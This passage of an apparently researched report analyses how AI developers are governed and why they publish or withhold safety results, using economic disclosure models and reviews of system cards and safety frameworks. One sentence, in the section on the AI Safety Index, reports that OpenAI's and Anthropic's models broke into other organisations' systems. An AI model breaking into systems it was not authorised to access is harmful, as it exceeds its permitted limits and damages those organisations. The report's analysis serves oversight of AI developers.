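Private plaintiffs must also have bought or sold the shares, so customers and victims of misuse can't bring a claim under the rule. Buyers of listed shares can usually argue that they relied on a market price that reflected the false statement. Buyers of unlisted shares generally have to show that they relied on the statement itself, which would be hard for a fund that never read the system card.

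### Who controls each developer

Anthropic sold Class A shares to the public, with one vote each. The seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share through Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and issuing more Class A shares doesn't dilute it. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F vote generally splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes*.

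The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express reported that after the offering each founder had about 3.2% of that class, and that each founder's Class A stake carried 1.6% of the total vote. Together they therefore have about 22% of the Class A shares but about 61% of the votes, if they all vote the same way. Thezvi noted that Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, which have no ordinary votes.

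Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the company's only Class T share. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and they have included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The Class F and Class A shareholders elect the other three, two of whom are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The board has no separate seat for private investors.

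The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. A company spokesperson said so in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus. The trustees would have to replace directors until a majority of the board was willing to dismiss the chief executive.

The trustees' right to information is broader. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain that trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in certain cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. It must also give the trust advance notice of some major decisions. All three writers helped design the trust as Anthropic's lawyers, and they were describing its 2023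 terms.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's for-profit company. Delaware's attorney general set out further terms in October 2025, when she agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings and receives the same information as directors. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

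These formal powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's trust, but the people who hold them are less separate from the company. Nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, according to Gioino. The committee's chair is the main exception.

The founders of SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had about 52% of Alphabet's. Outside shareholders can propose that any of these companies publish more about safety, but the founders can vote the proposal down.

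| Developer | Who elects the directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Who outside the board has a special right to safety information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four, and Class F and Class A shareholders elect three | The board, most of which the trust can replace | The trust, with exceptions |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board, which the foundation can replace | The foundation's safety committee |
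| xAI | SpaceX shareholders, with Musk holding about 85% of votes | SpaceX's board, which Musk can replace | No comparable body |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding about 61% of votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | No comparable body |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet shareholders, with Page and Brin holding about 52% of votes | Alphabet's managers, who answer to its board | No comparable body |

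### Arguments about the trust and the foundation

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School doubt that people with the power to override investors can protect a company's mission. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop licensing the brand to its Israeli partner. Gioino reports that boycotts and lawsuits followed, and that Unilever lost at least $20 billion in market value within months. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to the brand in Israel, which the directors had tried to prevent.

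The fall in Unilever's value is weaker evidence than it looks, because Unilever also made an unpopular bid for a consumer health business in those months. The failure of the directors' plan is better evidence, and Fried sees the same result at OpenAI. Fried told Gioino that the directors who fired Altman in 2023 did not trust him to run the company safely, but they left and he kept his job. Fried argues that the foundation's directors are hardly more constrained today.

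Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's trust because a large enough majority of investors could abolish it. Fried expects trustees who know this to push for safety but back down before imposing heavy losses. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats the same provision as the trust's main weakness, and objects that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. The disagreement is over whether trustees should be able to force a serious loss on investors who object. The power to abolish the trust limits the damage trustees can do to investors, but it may also remove the trust's protection of the public when safety costs most.

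Morley and colleagues called the provision a failsafe and said the majority it required would grow over time. But thezvi reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. If that reading is right, the trustees now have to worry less about outside investors and more about the managers they oversee.

The trustees' aims are also in doubt. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, said in Anthropic's announcement of a new director that the trust's role is to appoint directors who balance the company's commitment to stockholders with its public benefit mission. thezvi accordingly calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such trustees might insist on honest accounts and competent directors without asking for more safety metrics.

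When Anthropic listed, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories included Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on contracts. Critics pointed out that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if safeguards were inadequate. The trust existed at the time but did not prevent the change.

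Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim. She was proud that AI companies were thinking about such structures, but said a crisis like OpenAI's could also happen at Anthropic.

### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh the interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. The purpose stated in Anthropic's certificate is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

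Anthropic's directors may consider the damage the company does to its shareholders' other investments. Ordinary company law gives directors less freedom. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a claim by a Meta shareholder, James McRitchie, that directors should consider such damage. The court held that directors of an ordinary corporation serve shareholders only as owners of that company. A pension fund with shares across the whole market therefore can't sue Meta's directors for ignoring the rest of its portfolio.

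A Delaware public benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, then reports facts and assesses its own success. The law doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, although the company can bind itself to do both. An AI developer could comply without including any dangerous-capability scores.

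Before a developer lists its shares, the statement may go only to its staff and a limited group of investors. Afterwards, anyone can become a stockholder by buying one share, so the statement is much harder to keep private.

Listing also lets many more stockholders sue. In an unlisted company, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough, or about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the $83 offering price.

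Such a suit can be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would approve of it. Members of the public can't sue under these provisions, even if the company has harmed them. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it, and gave this as a reason for creating the trust. The public can't enforce the trust's terms either. The only parties Morley and colleagues list as able to do so are the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough.

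### Whether listing restores owners' control

Listing gave Anthropic's outside owners a market price, regular filings and an easy way to sell, but not control. Protos reported that, according to the prospectus, Class A buyers can't change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that, also according to the prospectus, the voting structure could obstruct an unwanted merger, a direct offer to buy shareholders' shares, or an attempt to remove directors.

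The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which excuses it from some requirements for independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. The audit and pay committees remain fully independent, and the board has a safety and risk committee of two directors from outside management.

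Shareholders would gain some power if enough founders left. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, and Anthropic then takes back the Class F share, according to Libnanews. Class A shareholders would then decide general votes and elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. But the trust would still choose most of the directors, and directors would start serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of their own directors each year.

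Until then, outside owners influence the founders mainly through the share price. Dario Amodei had about 237 million shares after the offering, worth $19.7 billion at $83 each. A 10% fall in the price would cost him about $2 billion on paper, or about $400 million if he keeps his pledge to give 80% of his shares to charity, so he has a reason to avoid accidents. Owners who suspect him of hiding a bad test result can sell their shares, but they can't vote in managers who would publish more. The same is true at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet as long as their founders keep most of the votes.

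## Models of when a company reports a result and when it stays silent

Owners who can't vote managers out, and members of the public who have no vote, can still draw conclusions from what a company doesn't publish. If they assume the worst about every missing result, the company gains nothing by leaving one out. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when readers will make this assumption, mostly in work on sellers, buyers and share prices.

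To apply their models to safety metrics, suppose each AI developer tests its AI system and gets a safety score between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Every score is equally likely, so the average is 0.5. Readers learn the score only if the developer publishes it, and the developer wants them to think it is as high as possible.

### Unravelling

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies in this position publish everything, because readers assume that a company that stays silent has the worst result. Economists call this unravelling.

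Suppose readers begin by assuming that a silent developer is average, with a score of 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 then publishes. Those still silent average 0.25, so readers lower their estimate to match. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now look worse than they are, so they publish too. The estimate for those still silent falls to 0.125, then 0.0625, and so on towards 0. In the end, only a developer with a score of exactly 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

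The process can't stop earlier, as Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides. If all companies below some cut-off stay silent, their average is below the cut-off, so a company just under it would do better to publish.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called the readers' attitude "extreme skepticism". His model also covers vague statements, such as when a seller reports a range that contains the true value instead of the value itself. A sceptical buyer then assumes the worst value in the range. A sceptical reader of Anthropic's judgement that a model falls short of CB-2, its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, would likewise assume that the model only just falls short. Anthropic would therefore gain by publishing a more exact result whenever the margin was wide.

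Unravelling depends on several assumptions:

- Publishing costs nothing.
- Readers know that the company has a result.
- The company can't publish a false result.
- The company has only one result and did not pick it from several.
- Every reader prefers a higher score.
- Readers notice what is missing and draw the right conclusion, which researchers have tested in laboratory experiments.

At least one of these assumptions usually fails. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed research on how sellers report quality and concluded that unravelling often does not occur. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) expect the same of AI suppliers, who can highlight favourable benchmarks and say less about limitations and safety risks. The models below drop the assumptions one or two at a time, and each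 predicts a different pattern of silence.

### When publishing costs something

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. Call it c, and measure it in the same units as the score, so that a developer that publishes a score of x ends up with x − c. If all developers below a threshold T stay silent, readers put a silent developer at the average of 0 and T, which is T/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

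T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

If publishing costs 0.1, developers withhold scores below 0.2. A developer with a score of 0.15 would be left with 0.05 if it published, but readers credit it with 0.1 if it stays silent. At a cost of 0.25, half of all developers stay silent, and at 0.5 or more, none publish.

An AI developer might stay silent about a result to avoid paying outside experts to verify it, or because rivals would gain an advantage from reading it. Reporting results about biology or hacking carries the further risk that a criminal will use the details.

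Smith notes that these costs leave companies worse off on average. Readers' estimates average 0.5 whether companies publish or not, because every company that looks better makes the silent ones look worse. With a cost of 0.1, four companies in five pay it, and the average company gets 0.42 instead of 0.5. Each would gain if it could commit to never publishing. Publication may still benefit society, for instance when rivals learn something useful, so a company's reluctance to publish doesn't show that its result has little value to others.

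Critics often object that the model assumes the same cost of publishing for every score. In AI the worst results probably have the highest cost, because their details would help criminals most. Suppose the cost falls evenly from 0.2 for a score of 0 to nothing for a score of 1. The average cost across all scores is still 0.1, but the threshold below which a developer stays silent rises from 0.2 to 0.29. A developer worried about misuse would then withhold many of the same results as one worried about embarrassment.

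### When readers doubt that a test was run

In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped a different assumption, that a company always has a result to publish. In his model it may have none, and it can't prove that it has none. A company with a bad result can therefore stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test.

Let p be the probability that a developer has a result. A share 1 − p of developers have none, and their models' scores average 0.5. A further share pT have a result below the threshold T and withhold it, and their scores average T/2. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they estimate a silent developer's score by averaging across both. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T must equal that estimate:

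T = [(1 − p) × ½ + pT × T/2] / [(1 − p) + pT].

Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p.

| Chance that a developer has a result (p) | Developers withhold scores below (T) | Developers hiding a result, out of 100 | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22 | 68% |
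| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9 | 90% |

The threshold is always below 0.5, so no developer hides an above-average result. It falls as readers become more certain that the developer ran the test. When readers are 99% sure, a developer can hide only a very bad score, and readers rightly suspect almost every silent developer of hiding one.

A company can therefore hide less when outsiders are sure that a test was run, even if nobody forces it to publish the result. A developer can give outsiders this assurance by announcing a test in advance or by listing in its safety framework the tests it will run on every model. An outside tester can do so by saying publicly that it has delivered its findings, and lawmakers can do so by requiring the test.

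Legitimate reasons for silence make it easier for companies to hide bad results. Smith points out that the model works the same way if some companies have a result but can't credibly communicate it. A developer that withholds a good biology result only to keep the details from criminals is in that position. Its silence makes another developer's silence about a bad result less suspicious.

Dye's model fits some safety metrics better than others. Smith thinks it suits drug trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders can't predict, but doubts that it explains silence about earnings, because a company always knows something about its earnings. Similarly, readers can assume that a large developer has tested its newest model's hacking ability. They have less reason to assume that it has tested for a newly discovered kind of failure or tested a model it uses only internally.

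Later events can reveal that a company withheld a result. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered what happens when investors learn of bad news from another source. Suppose a developer has a score of 0.3 and stays silent while readers estimate it at 0.41. An independent researcher then reports a weakness, and readers lower their estimate to 0.2. The developer now gains by publishing its 0.3, which shows that the problem is less serious than readers fear. If the test is dated before the researcher's report, readers can see that the developer had been withholding the result.

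*Not Only What But also When* predicts that managers are more likely to disclose early when they care more about the short-term share price, for instance before the company issues shares or debt. By that reasoning, an AI developer would be more likely to publish good safety results early as its stock market listing approaches.

### Choosing which result to report

A developer usually runs many tests and can choose which results to publish. In one version of Milgrom's model, a salesman with several pieces of information reports the most favourable and withholds the rest.

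If a developer runs n independent tests whose scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability that all the scores are below x is xⁿ, so the best score averages n/(n + 1). The best of five averages 0.83 and the best of ten averages 0.91, although the true mean is 0.5. A developer that publishes ten results can also select them from a larger set. The published scores average 0.5 if it ran only those ten tests, but 0.89 if it ran 50 and published the top ten.

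Readers can correct for this if they know how many tests the developer ran. Suppose they know it ran five tests and published only the best score, 0.9. The other four scores must lie between 0 and 0.9, so readers can expect them to average 0.45, which makes the expected mean of all five 0.54. A reader who believes there was only one test will estimate the mean at 0.9. The number of tests is therefore worth publishing even when the scores are too sensitive to publish.

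The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but tests of one model often measure related things. If all five measured the same quality and each was off by at most 0.1 in either direction, the best result would overstate the truth by only about 0.07 on average. Reporting only the best result misleads most when the tests cover different subjects, such as hacking, biology and deception, because a good score on one is then weak evidence about the others.

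### Claims that nobody can check

Some safety claims contain nothing an outsider could verify, such as Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 were as robust as before. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) explains how much information they can convey.

Suppose readers want an accurate estimate of a model's score, and the developer wants them to overestimate it by a fixed amount, b. If the true score is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the developer wants readers to believe it is 0.4, but not 0.9, perhaps because disappointed customers would leave.

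Readers can't trust an exact figure from this developer, because it would exaggerate, but they can trust a rougher statement. Suppose the developer only calls a model "weak" or "strong", and readers take "strong" to mean a score above 0.3. They then estimate 0.15 for a model called weak and 0.65 for one called strong. A developer with a score of exactly 0.3 wants readers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. With a lower score it prefers "weak", and with a higher score "strong", so it tells the truth either way.

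With two grades, the dividing line is at ½ − 2b. Readers can trust at most two grades when b is 0.1, and up to seven when b is 0.01. Once b reaches 0.25, the developer's words convey nothing. A broad rating such as "low" or "very low" can therefore be more believable than an exact percentage that nobody can check.

A developer that always wants a better rating, however good its current one, can't communicate anything through unverifiable claims. Readers should ignore such claims unless somebody would punish the developer for lying.

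### Costly signals

A company can sometimes convince readers by doing something that would be too expensive for a worse company. In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), education shows employers which workers are able, even if it teaches the workers nothing, because able workers complete it more easily.

A developer might similarly promise to compensate customers for any damage its model causes. Suppose it would earn an extra $60 million if customers believed its model was safe. A careful developer expects to pay $20 million in compensation and a careless one $90 million. Only the careful developer makes the promise, so customers can rely on it as a sign of safety. If a reputation for safety were worth $100 million, both would make the promise, and customers could not use it to tell which developer was careful.

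Tomei and colleagues report that AI service providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities to maintain sales. If providers with poor safeguards offer the same terms, customers can't use the offers to tell which providers have better safeguards.

An expensive action signals safety only if it costs a careful developer less than a careless one. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next models presumably cost it money, but a careless developer could also afford to wait six weeks. The same is true of spending on safety, since a rich developer can spend more than a poor one whether or not it is more careful.

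### One message and two audiences

In the models described so far, every reader responds to a result in the same way. An AI developer may want to convince investors that its system is powerful and regulators that it is safe, but it has to publish one document that both will read.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a second audience can make an unverifiable claim credible. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to call its new model powerful. Investors would value the company more highly if they believed the claim, but regulators would impose restrictions. The gain in valuation is smaller if the model is ordinary, because investors soon find out.

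| | Gain if investors believe it is powerful | Cost if regulators believe it is powerful | Net result of a public claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is powerful | $10 billion | $6 billion | +$4 billion |
| The model is ordinary | $4 billion | $6 billion | −$2 billion |

In private, the developer would always tell investors that its model is powerful and regulators that it is ordinary, so neither would learn anything. It gains from calling the model powerful in public only when that is true, so both audiences can believe what it says publicly.

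This depends on how strongly regulators respond. If restrictions cost the developer only $2 billion, it would always claim to have a powerful model, and if they cost $12 billion, it never would. Farrell and Gibbons also showed that a company that would be honest with one group in private can lose that group's trust when it addresses a second group at the same time, because it has a reason to mislead the second group.

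Frank Gigler applied similar reasoning to financial forecasts in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (1994). A company that forecasts high demand pleases investors but encourages rivals to compete harder. The threat from rivals discourages exaggeration, so investors can believe the forecast without an audit.

No audience gives a developer a reason to be modest about safety, because investors, customers and regulators are all glad to hear that a model is safe. A developer can also claim both power and safety in the same document, by publishing a high hacking score alongside a claim that its safeguards will stop criminals from using that ability. The conflict between audiences helps make the claim about power credible, but the claim about safeguards still needs outside verification.

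A second audience can also make a company withhold facts that readers could check. Smith describes a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton in which good news about a company's market encourages a competitor to enter. The company discloses the news if the competitor will probably enter anyway, but may stay silent if the news would determine whether it enters. By analogy, an AI developer is likely to be most reluctant to publish a capability score when regulators are undecided whether to act.

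Wagenhofer's model of the same year covers any outside party that can harm the company after hearing good news. In some cases, the company discloses only middling results. For an AI developer, these would be capability scores high enough to interest investors but too low to worry regulators.

*Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) found that when customers value a product's features differently, a company may keep quiet about quality even if disclosure is free. For example, a bank may want an AI model that refuses every suspicious request, while a security researcher wants one that refuses very few, so publishing the refusal rate would please one and put off the other.

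### How the freedom to hide results encourages risk

Control over disclosure can also change which risks a manager takes. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) models a manager who chooses a project that outsiders can't observe and who may later get evidence of its outcome. The manager can publish or hide that evidence before the true outcome becomes known.

Their numerical example can describe a choice between two ways of protecting an AI model. An established method is certain to achieve a result of 4, while an experimental method is equally likely to achieve 6 or 0, for an average of 3. Suppose the manager has a 40% chance of getting evidence and cares only about what outsiders believe before they learn the true result.

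If outsiders expect the manager to use the established method, they will assume a result of 4 when they hear nothing. Suppose the manager secretly uses the experimental method instead:

- With 60% probability there is no evidence, and outsiders believe 4.
- With 20% probability the evidence shows 0. The manager hides it, and outsiders believe 4.
- With 20% probability the evidence shows 6. The manager publishes it, and outsiders believe 6.

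Outsiders' estimate averages 4.4, so the manager prefers the experimental method even though it is worse. But outsiders can work this out, so they come to expect the experimental method and lower their estimate for a silent manager to 2.25. The manager's average falls to 3. If the manager went back to the established method, the average would be only 2.95, because outsiders would still assume the experimental method whenever the manager had no evidence to show.

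The manager ends up with 3 instead of 4, and would have done better with no control over what outsiders learn. Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that the loss can approach, but not exceed, half of the best possible result. The problem disappears if the manager is certain to have evidence, because unravelling then forces disclosure, or if the manager cares only about the true outcome.

Paying managers in shares doesn't necessarily help. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the same problem can arise when a manager faithfully serves the shareholders, if some shareholders may need to sell their shares before the true outcome is known.

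Outside scrutiny can reduce the risk-taking. Suppose a rival or critic may also get evidence, and would publish only bad news. With no critic, a manager who has a 40% chance of getting evidence achieves, in the worst case, 62.5% of the best possible result. This rises to 73% if the critic has a 20% chance of getting evidence, and to 100% if the critic's chance is also 40%. If the critic's chance rises to 60%, the worst case falls to 67%, because the threat of bad publicity makes the manager too cautious to choose projects that might do very well or very badly.

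In a variant of the model, managers favour projects that are more likely to produce evidence they can publish. This preference would draw an AI developer towards safeguards that improve benchmark results, as a bonus for a published score would. The models fit the choice of a safeguard better than they fit decisions about catastrophe, because a company could not hide a catastrophe for long and its managers would presumably want to avoid one even if they could hide it.

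### What to look for in the evidence

| Model | Prediction about safety metrics | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unravelling | Developers publish every result, good or bad | Developers don't publish results that outsiders know they have |
| Costly disclosure | Developers withhold low scores, especially where verification is expensive or details are dangerous | Developers withhold results that would cost almost nothing to publish |
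| Doubt about testing | Developers publish more once outsiders know which tests they ran | Developers stay silent after outsiders learn of a test |
| Choice among results | Published scores are better than the full set of scores | Outsiders who see every score find the same average |
| Cheap talk | Claims without figures are broad and reveal little | Exact claims that nobody could check turn out to be accurate |
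| Costly signals | Safer developers make promises that careless ones avoid | Careless developers make the same promises |
| Two audiences | Developers describe a model's power differently to investors and regulators when they can address them separately | Developers give both audiences the same account in private |
| Disclosure and risk-taking | Developers take more risks where outsiders can't get evidence of their own | Outside scrutiny makes no difference to the risks they take |

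Costly disclosure and outsiders' doubt about whether the developer ran the test both explain missing low scores, but they call for different remedies. If doubt is the reason, proof that the developer ran the test is enough. If cost is the reason, proof won't change much, and somebody would have to reduce the cost, for example by letting the developer report a dangerous result confidentially.

The amount a developer publishes is a poor guide to how safe its models are. Smith shows that in Dye's model, if scores follow a bell curve, a company that readers already know to be better than its rivals is no more likely to disclose. Readers expect higher scores from it, so the score above which it publishes is also higher. If one developer publishes more than another, it may be because its disclosure costs are lower or because readers are more certain that it ran the tests.

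A disappointing result in a system card doesn't disprove selective disclosure either. With p at 0.9, a developer publishes every score above 0.24, including many well below average. But Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that standard models could not account for how often managers forecast bad news. The models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, and leave out their concern for their reputation and their fear of lawsuits.

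## What reviews of system cards and safety frameworks have found

Since late 2025, several groups have reviewed system cards and safety frameworks and found large gaps. Developers would leave few gaps if readers always assumed the worst about a missing result. The groups' scores are hard to compare because some reviewers counted what a developer disclosed and others judged whether it was good enough.

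### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored how open companies are about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. The researchers contacted 23 companies in April 2025. Seven wrote reports about themselves, and the researchers wrote reports on six others. They scored all 13 out of 100, let the companies respond, and published the results in December. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and the other twelve averaged about 36.

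The average in the previous edition, in May 2024, was 58. The researchers redesigned the indicators in early 2025, so harder questions may explain part of the fall. The scores measure only openness, so a company that fully described a dangerous model would score well.

Developers disclose even less about many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had some safety information, but only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy. The safety sections often included a warning that a model might produce harmful content, but no explanation of how the model was tested or what made its safeguards fail.

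Chae and colleagues also counted safety-related words in each card and found that the count was almost unrelated to how often people downloaded the model. It depended more on the developer, with many such words in Meta's and Google's cards and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. If users rewarded disclosure, the most popular models should have had the fullest cards. The evidence is limited, because every model in the sample was popular and a word count is a crude measure of disclosure, but it doesn't suggest that users press developers to disclose more.

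### Which risks the documents cover

The broadest review is the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. Not every expert graded every area, and each could choose how to weight the indicators. The overall score is the average across the six areas, on the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

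| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

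Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The grades predate OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

The experts found that even the leading companies defined dangerous capabilities narrowly, and one expert complained that these companies did not discuss how they chose which risks to test for. Meta left out tests of manipulation, and xAI published no data on whether its model could do AI research. No company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, on the flagship model under review. Such trials bear more directly on misuse than a model's exam scores do. The Future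 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, had already described the range of risks as narrow and external reviews as "far from independent".

The 2026 experts also criticised OpenAI because outsiders finished testing one of its models only after the company's staff were already using it widely. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use. The others may have done better or worse, but they avoided this criticism because they didn't disclose the same information. Reviewers who want more disclosure can therefore penalise the company that provides it.

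### Whether the evidence supports the conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked developers' safety claims on several websites, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic covered risks without showing that their models were safe. The models often did well on tests of biology and hacking, but the companies usually did not explain why they still considered them safe. He also thought that the companies' tests did not bring out the models' full abilities, and so underestimated what they could do.

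Samadi read eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from a test result to the decision to release. The answer varied even within one company. In its system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium because persuasion, the highest-risk category, scored medium. Readers may remember only the rating. In the card for the later o1, OpenAI warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting or longer runs might bring out more ability.

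The clearest documents separated the assessment of a model's risk from the safeguards applied in response. Meta reported that Muse Spark probably reached its high-risk category for chemistry and biology before safeguards, then argued that the safeguards reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, so a reader who doubts the conclusion knows to examine the safeguards. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it released the model with the stronger protections that the threshold required. But Samadi found that the companies kept much of the evidence behind such decisions internal. These findings are one reader's judgement of eight documents, made without a scoring system that others could repeat.

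### What safety frameworks commit developers to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, which had lowered Anthropic's rating in 2024 and 2025. An earlier SaferAI review, also using 65 criteria, scored a framework 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100% if it met the criterion in exemplary fashion, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

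In the December 2025 scoring, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. To test whether the marks were low only because the criteria were unrealistic for a young industry, Stelling and colleagues took the best mark that any company had earned on each criterion. A company that copied all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median.

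| Part of the framework | Score from copying the best existing practices | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and thresholds | 39% | 17% |

Many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and often did not name who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. Several companies measured their risk against what competitors were doing, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy.

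Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account. Of all the reviews, this is the most direct support for the view that safety documents mainly serve managers. However, the scoring supports only the finding that the frameworks give outsiders little to enforce. The team did not observe managers using the frameworks, which may also be too vague to help executives.

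METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers 12 policies without scoring them, gives a more favourable impression. All 12 mention accountability and how the company will update the policy, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues looked at accountability in more detail and found a median score of 0% for having an executive in charge of risk. Both results can be right, because a policy can mention accountability without saying who is accountable.

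Such a count also doesn't show when companies weaken their commitments. METR's December 2025 version listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies with conditions for halting development. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's experts judged that all four had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

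### Counting disclosures and weighing them by harm

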